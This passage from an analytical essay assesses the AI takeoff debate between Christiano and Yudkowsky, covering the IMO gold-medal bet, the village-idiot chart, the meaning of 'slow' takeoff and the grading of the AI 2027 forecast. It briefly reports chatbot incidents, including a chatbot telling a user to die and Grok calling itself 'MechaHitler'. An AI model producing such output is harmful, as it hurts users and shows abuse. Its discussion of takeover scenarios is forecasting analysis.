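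|---|---|---|
| 16%, the figure he gave | 1.0 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

Other people made bolder forecasts. One commenter under the post put gold at 30%, and in early 2023 another person bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. Another commenter believed most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. So Yudkowsky deserves credit for being less wrong than Christiano, but plenty of people with no particular view about takeoff would have deserved more.

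Christiano's post originally said that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should, after a gold medal, trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the two-to-one ratio is right for the forecasts themselves, but that people want to compare the two men's models of the world, and a guess made in a few hours doesn't represent either model well.

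A single bet on a low probability can't tell anyone much, and the two men found no other numerical disagreement that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had first named several things that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a four-year doubling of the world economy. Christiano offered a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He conceded that Yudkowsky would have trouble collecting before 2045 unless the world was ending.

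### Silver in 2024

DeepMind came close to gold a year early. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that two of its programs had together scored 28 points out of 42, when the gold threshold was 29. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the 2024 problems, scored the answers.

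The programs did not work under contest conditions. People first translated the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, and AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems while it worked. Some commenters suspected that the translators had given away an answer, because the formal statement of problem 6 contained the number that contestants had to find. Gowers explained that the program had found the number on its own, by generating several hundred guesses and eliminating many of them with simple counterexamples.

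The programs finished one point short of gold, but the bet allowed no partial credit, so they needed to solve one more whole problem. Christiano had said in advance that a bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, and had loosely put the chance of one at 20%.

The result also fits his earlier view of how an AI might do well. He had worried about specialised provers, which he expected to be good at geometry, functional equations and the easiest problems. In 2025 he wrote that this was "a pretty good match" for what had happened, and that such abilities would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

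Christiano's hardest-problem event did not occur, although the programs solved problem 6, which contestants found hardest and only five of them solved. Problem 6 was a functional equation, which counts as algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the second exception in his rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest of 2024. The programs did not solve problem 3 or problem 5, which was also combinatorics.

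### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and offered no solution to problem 6.

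Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system had earned the same score on the same five problems, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but did not examine the system that had produced them. Both companies scored exactly 35, the gold threshold.

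| | DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
| Form of the problems | Formal, after human translation | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Graders | Gowers and Myers | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists |
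| Hardest problem by Christiano's rule | 3, unsolved | 6, unsolved | 6, unsolved |

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted at length in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, warned against quick comparisons with human contestants. He said a team of students would do far better if it had several days for each problem, if its members could work together, or if the leader could submit only the best answers. The team would also look better if the leader could quietly withdraw it after it failed. Tao said he would not comment on any company's own result unless it had disclosed its method beforehand.

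His warning is a good reason to distrust comparisons with the students, but it matters less for the bet. Christiano's terms allowed a system to produce many drafts and pick one, and they allowed any number of companies to try. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, which the terms did not forbid as long as nobody adjusted the system after seeing the questions. Outsiders have to take the companies' word that nobody did, but Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest.

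The market price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market has since resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky won the bit of epistemic credit.

Christiano was also right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so neither exception in his rule applied and problem 6 counted as the hardest. No AI solved it. Earlier years don't change the answer, because no AI had reached the level of any medal before 2024. But Yudkowsky never put a number on this event, so Christiano gets no bits for having doubted it. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason. The bet itself was clear enough, since both men had put a number on gold, but the unsolved sixth problem changes how much anyone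 should learn from the result.

### What Christiano had said he would conclude

In 2022 Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also see it as some support for Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict, and as a sign that his own error bars were too narrow.

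The first of these changes concerns when AI arrives and the second concerns takeoff, and they are about the same size in bits. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, which is one bit. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3, or 1.2 bits. To be consistent, Christiano also had to lower both estimates if no AI won gold, but only slightly, because he expected that outcome. With an 8% chance of gold, his forecast for 2040 would have fallen from 25% to about 24%, and his probability for a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

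If AI arrives earlier, there is less time for a slow takeoff, so the change in dates could explain part of the change in Christiano's view of takeoff, but it can't easily explain all of it. Even if every takeoff before 2040 were hard and every later one were slow, a 15-point rise in the chance of arrival by 2040 would add only 15 points to the chance of a hard takeoff, and his estimate rose by 20. Unless he also expected AI much earlier within the period before 2040, he must have thought that a gold medal was direct evidence about takeoff.

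He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and "sociological facts", such as who decides to work on a problem, limit takeoff, and that smooth growth in the scale of machine learning matters less. If a small team can bring one ability forward by years once it tries, the same may be true of other abilities.

Christiano also listed what the bet would not test. He had no trend in theorem proving to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be little evidence about whether trends hold. Investment in the field had been low, so the result would not test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded areas. Theorem proving also had little economic value, so the result would not show whether huge sums flow into valuable industries before superhuman AI. These are most of the claims the two men had argued about in 2021.

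He also promised that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, as happened, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less. In 2025, before the contest, he blamed part of his low estimate on a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in his own field. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected, which is about as surprising as an event with an 8% chance.

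A commenter in 2023, almost certainly Christiano, explained why an AI winning gold should affect estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Olympiad problems take people about an hour and a half each, and the hardest research problems in mathematics take 100 to 1,000 times as long, or from a month to most of a year. Transformative research probably requires solving problems somewhere in between. The commenter expected that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, or equivalent gains in methods, would close the gap if combined with a similar effort to build training data for particular kinds of research. If an AI had won gold in 2023, the commenter would have expected transformative AI well before 2030, though this has no bearing on the shape of takeoff.

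In spring 2026, Christiano reportedly put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. This was a move in the direction he had promised, but much else had happened by then that could also have changed his estimate.

### Whether gold was a jump

People immediately disagreed about whether gold in 2025 was a leap or just the expected next step after silver. Those who saw a leap had good evidence that the result surprised people. The Manifold price fell from 82% in the spring to 45% by 12 July, days before the contest. Part of that fall may reflect Christiano's strict terms, which traders had to consider along with AI's mathematical ability. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the result surprised many of the company's own researchers.

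In 2024 DeepMind needed two specialised programs, people to translate the problems into formal language, and days of computing. A year later, general language models worked from the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose training, with very little work aimed at the olympiad. Gary Marcus objected that nobody outside the company had yet seen evidence that the method was general, and that the score was only slightly better than DeepMind's a year before.

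Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues the opposite, based on how difficult the problems were. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five that the models solved 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. The sixth was also one of only three since 2000 rated as high as 50.

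AI had already solved harder problems than any it solved at the 2025 contest. In 2024 AlphaProof solved one rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. Even a Gemini model already on sale solved the 2025 contest's problem rated 25, using many attempts and a procedure for choosing among them. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had passed AlphaProof. Epoch AI credits the new models mainly with reliability, since they had one submission for each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

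The proofs support this reading. On the first problem, the easiest for people, a human can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Both companies' models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. On the third problem, the models followed the obvious route, as the students did.

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, gave a 5% chance before the contest that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. Models solved problem 3, so his forecast, taken literally, was badly wrong. He replied that the problem had turned out unusually easy, with more than 15% of contestants solving it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in ten years. That is a fair point about the problem, but his difficulty ratings don't explain why language models got so good at proofs so soon, which he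 acknowledged he had not expected.

How early AI won gold depends on which year's forecast one compares it with. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes forecasters' median predicted date from each of four years.

| Forecast made in July of | Median date for gold | How early gold came |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 | 18 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 4 years |
| 2023 | 2028 | 3 years |
| 2024 | 2026 | 1 year |

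Most of the correction to the forecasts came in the first year, long before any AI had won a medal. In that year, progress on an easier set of competition problems was much faster than forecast. Some of the correction may also have come from people looking at the problems properly for the first time, as Christiano did. By 2024, when an AI had reached silver, forecasts for gold were only a year later than its actual arrival in 2025.

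The number of winners also fits poorly with a sudden leap by one project. Google and OpenAI reached the same score within days, by somewhat different methods. A smaller company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs. An AI would still have won gold that week without OpenAI's result, which looks like a small team's gamble on an idea that Brown said few others believed in.

The case for a step seems stronger on what AI could solve, while the case for a jump is stronger on how generally it could work. Yudkowsky earned his bit either way, because a fast but ordinary climb in a neglected field would have won him the bet as easily as a jump. He had said that he rarely found anything he thought 75% likely and Christiano 25%, because the future isn't that easy to predict. Christiano got the date wrong but did well on the details. He had thought a language model very unlikely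 to manage hard combinatorics, and in July 2025 no language model could find even the right answer to problem 6.

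## Why the same events produced opposite verdicts

The olympiad bet had a date, written terms and two probabilities, and people still disagreed about what the result showed. Most events in the takeoff debate had none of these. In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Some people on the forum LessWrong called it "sub-human-level AGI" and others found it "thoroughly underwhelming". A gradualist could see Gato as the weak general AI that comes before a strong one. Someone who thought it lacked generality in every sense that matters had no reason to count it as part of a trend towards AGI.

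The people who wrote scorecards also agreed about most of what had happened, but they differed in what they chose to score and how.

### Which forecast to score

Participants in the September 2025 discussion used three different texts to judge the same advance, in which language models went from barely reasoning in late 2024 to gold-medal level at the olympiad eight months later.

| Text | Forecast | Verdict on the event |
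|---|---|---|
| The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 | One AI leaves everything else behind within weeks or hours | Much too slow for foom |
| Christiano's essay, 2018 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Nothing to score yet, since output has not sped up |
| The Christiano–Yudkowsky dialogue, 2021 | Investment, revenue and coding ability grow before AGI | Christiano mildly ahead, though he lost the bet on gold |

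All three verdicts can be true at once. They conflict only when each scorer also names a winner of "the takeoff debate", which covered more than one question.

Christiano wrote that the old debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, whereas people now mostly discuss whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion as it develops AI. He called this "just not the same game in any qualitative sense". Anyone who scores the old question will mark Yudkowsky down, because leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars. The newer question is still open. If one company grew thirtyfold in a short time, Yudkowsky would look largely right about speed, even though it would be nothing like the small team he imagined in 2008.

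### The village idiot and Einstein

Scorers who choose the same text can still disagree about what it meant. The September 2025 discussion began with a chart that Yudkowsky used to draw in lectures on the intelligence explosion and described in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, reprinted on Read the Sequences. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale put a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continued far to the right. He called the distance between the two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs", since their brains have the same parts. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected in 2006 that Einstein belonged far to the right, Yudkowsky was speechless. He had reserved that end for minds such as a Jupiter-sized computer.

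The chart had no units or time axis, and early readers noticed. In the comments on the original Overcoming Bias post, one reader suggested that Hofstadter might simply have thought chimpanzees were closer to the village idiot than the idiot was to Einstein. Another did not accept that intelligence is a single quantity. A third, who meant to support Yudkowsky, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, so even the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. This supports him less than the reader thought, because a measure that puts a mouse next to Einstein can't show how hard it is to get from one to the other. In *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of the essay, people were still arguing about whether the village idiot was a severely disabled person or just the local simpleton.

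In 2025 someone wrote on X that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, or about 270 weeks. That is quick by the standards of the field, but in 2008 he had expected foom to take "weeks or hours".

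One reader was pleased to see Yudkowsky address what they regarded as his most obvious mistake. A second reader was confused. They took the essay's point to be that the differences between people reveal little about how much room there is above them, and thought nothing since 2008 had changed that. The first reader apologised for being sloppy and withdrew the criticism, but Yudkowsky told them to take nothing back. He had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and he hadn't thought anyone was talking about the room above Einstein.

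The second reader interpreted the essay better, because it is about brain designs and spends most of its length on imaginary minds far beyond ours. But Yudkowsky drew the chart in lectures about a rapid explosion of intelligence, where an audience would naturally take "tiny" to mean "soon crossed". The chart is mistaken only if it is read as a claim about speed rather than room, and Yudkowsky has admitted that mistake.

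Some people accepted the reading about speed but still doubted that the chart was wrong. One argued that language models rose quickly to roughly human level because they learn from human writing, which is easy to collect, and then slowed down because nobody can assemble a similar body of text by geniuses. If so, the chart may still hold for an AI that learns in some other way. A respondent saw no slowdown, since METR's time horizons had risen at least as steeply after the first phase as during it. A third participant suggested that the two agreed about the growth but judged its suddenness over different periods. The first was considering a single training run, in which a network goes from random noise to near-human ability in months, and the second was considering several years of new models.

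Others thought the models' enormous knowledge compensated for mediocre intelligence, so their slow climb through the human range didn't show how far apart an idiot and a genius are. Some concluded that human ability varies widely, and that the similarity of human brains had never been evidence against this. One person would have called the curve nearly vertical even if getting from idiot to Einstein had taken another ten years, two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research.

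A 2025 comment on the essay also clashed with the 2023 review of the Hanson debate. The review had credited Hanson with expecting AI designs to converge, but the commenter gave Yudkowsky the credit. Yudkowsky had written that Einstein's brain might differ from the village idiot's only by "engine tweaks", and the commenter thought the same was true of GPT-5 and Meta's weaker Llama 4, which have much the same design and training. The commenter also thought Hanson would have been surprised in 2008 by how similar and how unspecialised the models are. This seems wrong about similarity, because Hanson had explicitly forecast that designs would settle on a common form. It is more plausible about specialisation, since he had expected an AI to consist of many separate modules.

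### Did Christiano call it a failure?

A smaller dispute about wording shows how a summary can turn a doubtful forecast into a failed one. Yudkowsky had said that superhuman AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry, and a writer reported that Christiano had cited this as a failed prediction. Christiano's sentence said that Yudkowsky had incorrectly predicted that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and it also mentioned his view about the small group. A reader objected that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs prediction.

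The writer agreed that "failed prediction" was a poor summary and changed it to "evidence against Eliezer's judgment and expertise", confident that Christiano had meant this. The writer and the reader also disagreed about Christiano's remark that nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had at the time of the debate. The reader thought this might mean only that the idea looked worse than before.

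The reader was right about the forecast. Nobody has built a superhuman AI, so a forecast about who will build it first cannot have failed, although the cost of recent AI projects has made it less likely to come true. Christiano's claim was more careful than the summary. He thought Yudkowsky had few precise predictions that he would stand behind, so it wasn't clear that anyone could evaluate his record, "but I think they'd look bad if he'd made them". That is a fair opinion about Yudkowsky's judgement, but it doesn't count as a failed forecast, because Yudkowsky either didn't make the forecast precisely or could still be right.

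### What "slow" means

In the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, LessWrong writer Raemon admitted to having long misunderstood "slow" to mean that takeoff would take more calendar time. Christiano had used it to mean smooth, and because he also expected AI to arrive fairly late, people had little reason to notice the difference.

Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be quicker than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI to improve AI all along, so the gains compound from the start, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to its own development until near the end. Raemon worried that officials who heard "slow takeoff" would think they had plenty of time, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One commenter took "fast" to mean the slope of the curve, and so read even the post's title differently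 from Raemon. This commenter wanted separate labels for whether takeoff is rapid or gradual and for whether it comes soon or late.

The AI 2027 scenario, in which takeoff lasts through 2027, shows how much depends on the label.

| What "slow" could mean | The scenario's takeoff |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is still far off | Fast, since it arrives in 2027 |
| Takeoff lasts much longer than weeks or hours | Slow, since it lasts about a year |
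| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Fast |
| Ability rises without a jump | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because the scenario describes a series of AI systems that each speed up work on the next, which one could call smooth. But a commenter on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about the future of AI, read it as two separate stories, business as usual until early 2027 and then a "MASSIVE discontinuity". If the scenario came true, a scorer could credit Yudkowsky because takeoff was fast by Christiano's test, or mark him down because it took at least fifty times as long as the short end of "weeks or hours".

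### Whether there is anything to score yet

The doubter in the September 2025 discussion refused to score the old debate because takeoff had not begun. A similar argument appeared in 2026 at Second Thoughts, whose writer claimed that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a more complicated path "do not diverge in their predictions" until strong AGI exists. Lifland commented that, taken literally, this meant there would be no evidence either way until then. Yet most of the article was an attempt to interpret the evidence. The writer agreed that the claim was overstated and changed it to "do not diverge much".

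Early scorecards can't distinguish between two forecasters who gave every event the same probability, but they provide weak evidence if the probabilities differed slightly. If one forecaster gave an event 60% and the other 50%, its occurrence favours the first by log₂(0.6/0.5), or about a quarter of a bit. Ten such events, all going the same way and independent of one another, would give odds of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, which is enough to matter. Real events are seldom independent, though. Higher revenue, more data centres and better coding tools largely share a cause, so counting them as three results exaggerates the evidence.

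Lifland expected a good deal of evidence before strong AGI, but thought people would need care and well-designed experiments to interpret it. He worried that many would not change their minds, because there might be no single piece of decisive evidence. The AI Futures Project was equally cautious about its own scenario, guessing in early 2026 that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

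### What a missing number costs

Yudkowsky gave few probabilities in 2021, and scorers disagree about how much this should count against him. One critic was frustrated that Christiano's attempts to get him to bet had gone "barely anywhere", and thought the olympiad bet was weak and almost unrelated to their dispute. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had spent many hours looking for something to bet on, even though he claimed to know more about AI's end point than about the path. Yudkowsky had also suggested that Christiano write down a long list of concrete predictions, which Yudkowsky would bet weakly against as a whole because he expected the future to be less predictable than Christiano did.

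The critic thought Christiano would take all the risk under this arrangement, while Yudkowsky compared him with an unstated standard. The critic would have preferred agreed terms and a numerical score for both men.

The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose Christiano lists ten independent events and gives each an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky gives each 60%. Christiano gains log₂(0.8/0.6), or 0.42 bits, for each event that happens, and Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.4/0.2), or one bit, for each that doesn't. If eight events happen, Christiano wins by 1.3 bits. If six happen, Yudkowsky wins by 1.5 bits, and at seven they are almost level. The list would be a good test only if Yudkowsky had actually said 60%. If he had said 70% and seven events happened, he would be 0.4 bits ahead. If he had said 50%, Christiano would be 0.8 bits ahead. If Yudkowsky gave no figure, each scorer has to guess one, and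 a sympathetic scorer will guess differently from a hostile one.

Counting how many of a forecaster's statements came true rewards vagueness. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 is so detailed because he thought it valuable to work out specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. He said that someone who avoids taking a stance is more likely to be right. Scoring in bits treats forecasters who are specific better, because a precise forecast scores highly when it comes true.

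### Odds that change sides

The commenter who found Christiano "mildly better" in September 2025 weighed the economy, coding and, in a later edit, the olympiad. We can use odds to see how much that verdict depends on the choice of items. Suppose the economy favours Christiano by 2 to 1 and coding favours him by 1.5 to 1. Both figures are invented, since neither man gave the probabilities needed to calculate them. The olympiad favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, the ratio of the two men's stated chances of gold. If the items are independent, the combined odds are the product of the three ratios.

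| What the scorer does | Calculation, as odds for Christiano | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all three | 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 for Christiano |
| Drops the economy as not yet testable | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 1.33 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| Treats coding as part of the economy | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | Even |
| Counts the olympiad at only 1.05 to 1 | 2 × 1.5 ÷ 1.05 = 2.9 | 2.9 to 1 for Christiano |

The scorers in all four rows could agree on every fact. The first two rows have different winners only because their scorers judge differently whether Christiano's economic forecast has come due. The last row uses the much smaller factor that a reader proposed to Christiano in 2022.

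Dropping the economic evidence entirely seems too harsh, because Christiano's forecast about investment can be tested now, even though his four-year doubling can't. Someone who keeps only the investment forecast might put it at 1.3 to 1, another invented figure, and the total would then be almost exactly even. None of these totals is far from even, and that matters more than which side is ahead. Odds of 1.5 to 1 are only 0.6 bits of evidence, and would move someone undecided to 60% for one side.

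### A forecast with dates and numbers

AI 2027 avoided most of these problems because its predictions included dates and figures. The AI Futures Project graded 15 of them for 2025. For each, it estimated how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning exactly on pace.

The headline figure of 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly on pace. Averaging all the predictions individually gave compute almost half the weight, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, because it considered compute less central than ability, which one can track directly. That is sensible, but someone who thinks compute drives everything else could defend the higher figure.

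The dates below come from dividing the scenario's timetable by each figure, and they show how much the choice of figure matters. The timetable starts at the scenario's publication in April 2025, and its takeoff fills the calendar year 2027. The dates leave out the slowdown in compute and staffing that the group also expects.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, lowest average by category | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
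| 65%, headline | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75%, mean of single predictions | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84%, median of single predictions | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average moves the start of takeoff by almost a year, although all four rows come from the same group and the same 15 predictions.

Even a single item could be scored as well behind the forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve was taken to be the forecast. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate had grown at 0.66 times the pace on the originally published forecast graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central curve from the same forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, the horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace.

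The largest dispute was about uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, that Kokotajlo's group had scored it at only 17%, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had been harsh on themselves. Since publishing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. He said uplift had risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure was an educated guess.

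The same writer cited a score of 80% for revenue. Lifland explained that this was the average of revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, and OpenAI's valuation, which was at 44% of the expected pace. An 80% average implies about 116% for revenue. The writer corrected the article. By then revenue had moved further ahead and valuations had caught up with the scenario, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a new estimate of 70 to 90%.

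The scenario's qualitative predictions were harder to grade. One was that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would no longer happen in late 2025. A footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not encouraged. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the group could not decide whether this counted, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. Another prediction was that developers would update models "frequently". One reader took this to mean something like daily or weekly learning and gave the group a B or B-minus for it.

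These disagreements are of the same kinds as those over Christiano and Yudkowsky, but much smaller. Reasonable choices put overall progress in 2025 at anywhere from 58% to 84% of the pace in AI 2027, and all of them found progress slower than the scenario. With the invented odds above, two reasonable choices led to different winners.

### Facts, words and weights

Disputes about words are the easiest to end. Yudkowsky told his reader what he had meant by the chart, and the writer who had misquoted Christiano changed a phrase. Using "smooth" where Christiano said "slow" would clear up much more of the confusion, as would naming the text being judged before giving a verdict. But clearer words would not make the verdicts agree, because a scorer can understand Christiano's test perfectly and still think it a poor measure.

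Most of the opposite verdicts came from giving the same evidence different weights. No measurement can show how much an olympiad medal should count compared with a trillion dollars of investment. Second Thoughts considered the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, then about $60 billion, extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores imply. Kokotajlo thought the growth in revenue should count for much more than anecdotes about companies struggling to use AI. Scorers can't prove that their weights are right, but they can publish them, as the AI Futures Project did with its averages.

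The few disagreements about facts matter most. One is whether today's language models are an early stage of superhuman AI or a separate technology that will level off. The answer determines how much their smooth progress counts against Yudkowsky. The people who argued about imitation and time horizons in 2025 could not answer this question, but more years of data will help.

The two sides also disagreed about how often technologies jump at all. During the 2021 conversations that included Christiano and Yudkowsky, a commenter tried to estimate this from a survey of past technologies and got 24%. One participant replied that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. This participant argued that the sudden leap in the power of explosives came from entirely new physics, that nobody could point to anything similar ahead for AI, and that AI researchers might already have found the easiest gains.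 A participant on the other side thought such counting was the wrong method. They argued that one should calculate the destructive power of the first atomic bomb from physics, and that the history of the telescope or the steam engine would not help.

These starting points can turn one piece of evidence into opposite conclusions. Suppose an event is four times as likely if AI is heading for a jump as if it isn't. Someone who gave a jump a 24% chance moves to 56% and now expects one. Someone who started at 5% moves to 17% and still doesn't. Both have multiplied their odds by four. A scorecard should report that factor, but many verdicts report the scorer's final view instead.

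### Do scorers simply favour their own side?

A simpler explanation is that people credit whichever side they already supported. Some of the evidence fits this, since Yudkowsky judged himself the winner over Hanson, and several people who had long expected a fast takeoff took each new model as support for one. The critic who listed Yudkowsky's bad forecasts in 2022 admitted that the examples were plausibly a biased sample. The critic added, in reflections posted under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

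Loyalty is a poor explanation for the verdicts, because people often scored against themselves. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky was asked whether GPT-3's shallow pattern-matching favoured Christiano's view. He said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's. Four years later he admitted his mistake about the distance from village idiot to Einstein. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the olympiad bet, and the former MIRI employee criticised forecasts from MIRI's own circle. The AI Futures Project chose the averaging method that made its scenario, AI 2027, look less accurate. This example is a little weaker, because the group had already moved its forecasts to later dates, and a lower score for the scenario fitted them.

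Loyalty also can't explain how one group could defend both 65% and 84% when grading its own forecast with one set of data. It doesn't explain the two readings of the chart either, since the reader who thought Yudkowsky was wrong conceded the point as soon as someone suggested another reading.

Bias could still enter earlier, when people choose what to score. A gradualist tends to remember the "weeks or hours" of 2008, while someone who expects a sudden change remembers the four-year doubling that has not begun. Each can then score the chosen text honestly. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because most scorers judged one text once, after they knew what had happened. A proper test would have scorers commit to the texts, readings and weights before looking at the results. The 2023 reviewer of the Hanson debate did part of this by keeping to one document, but chose and weighted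 the questions already knowing fifteen years of results.
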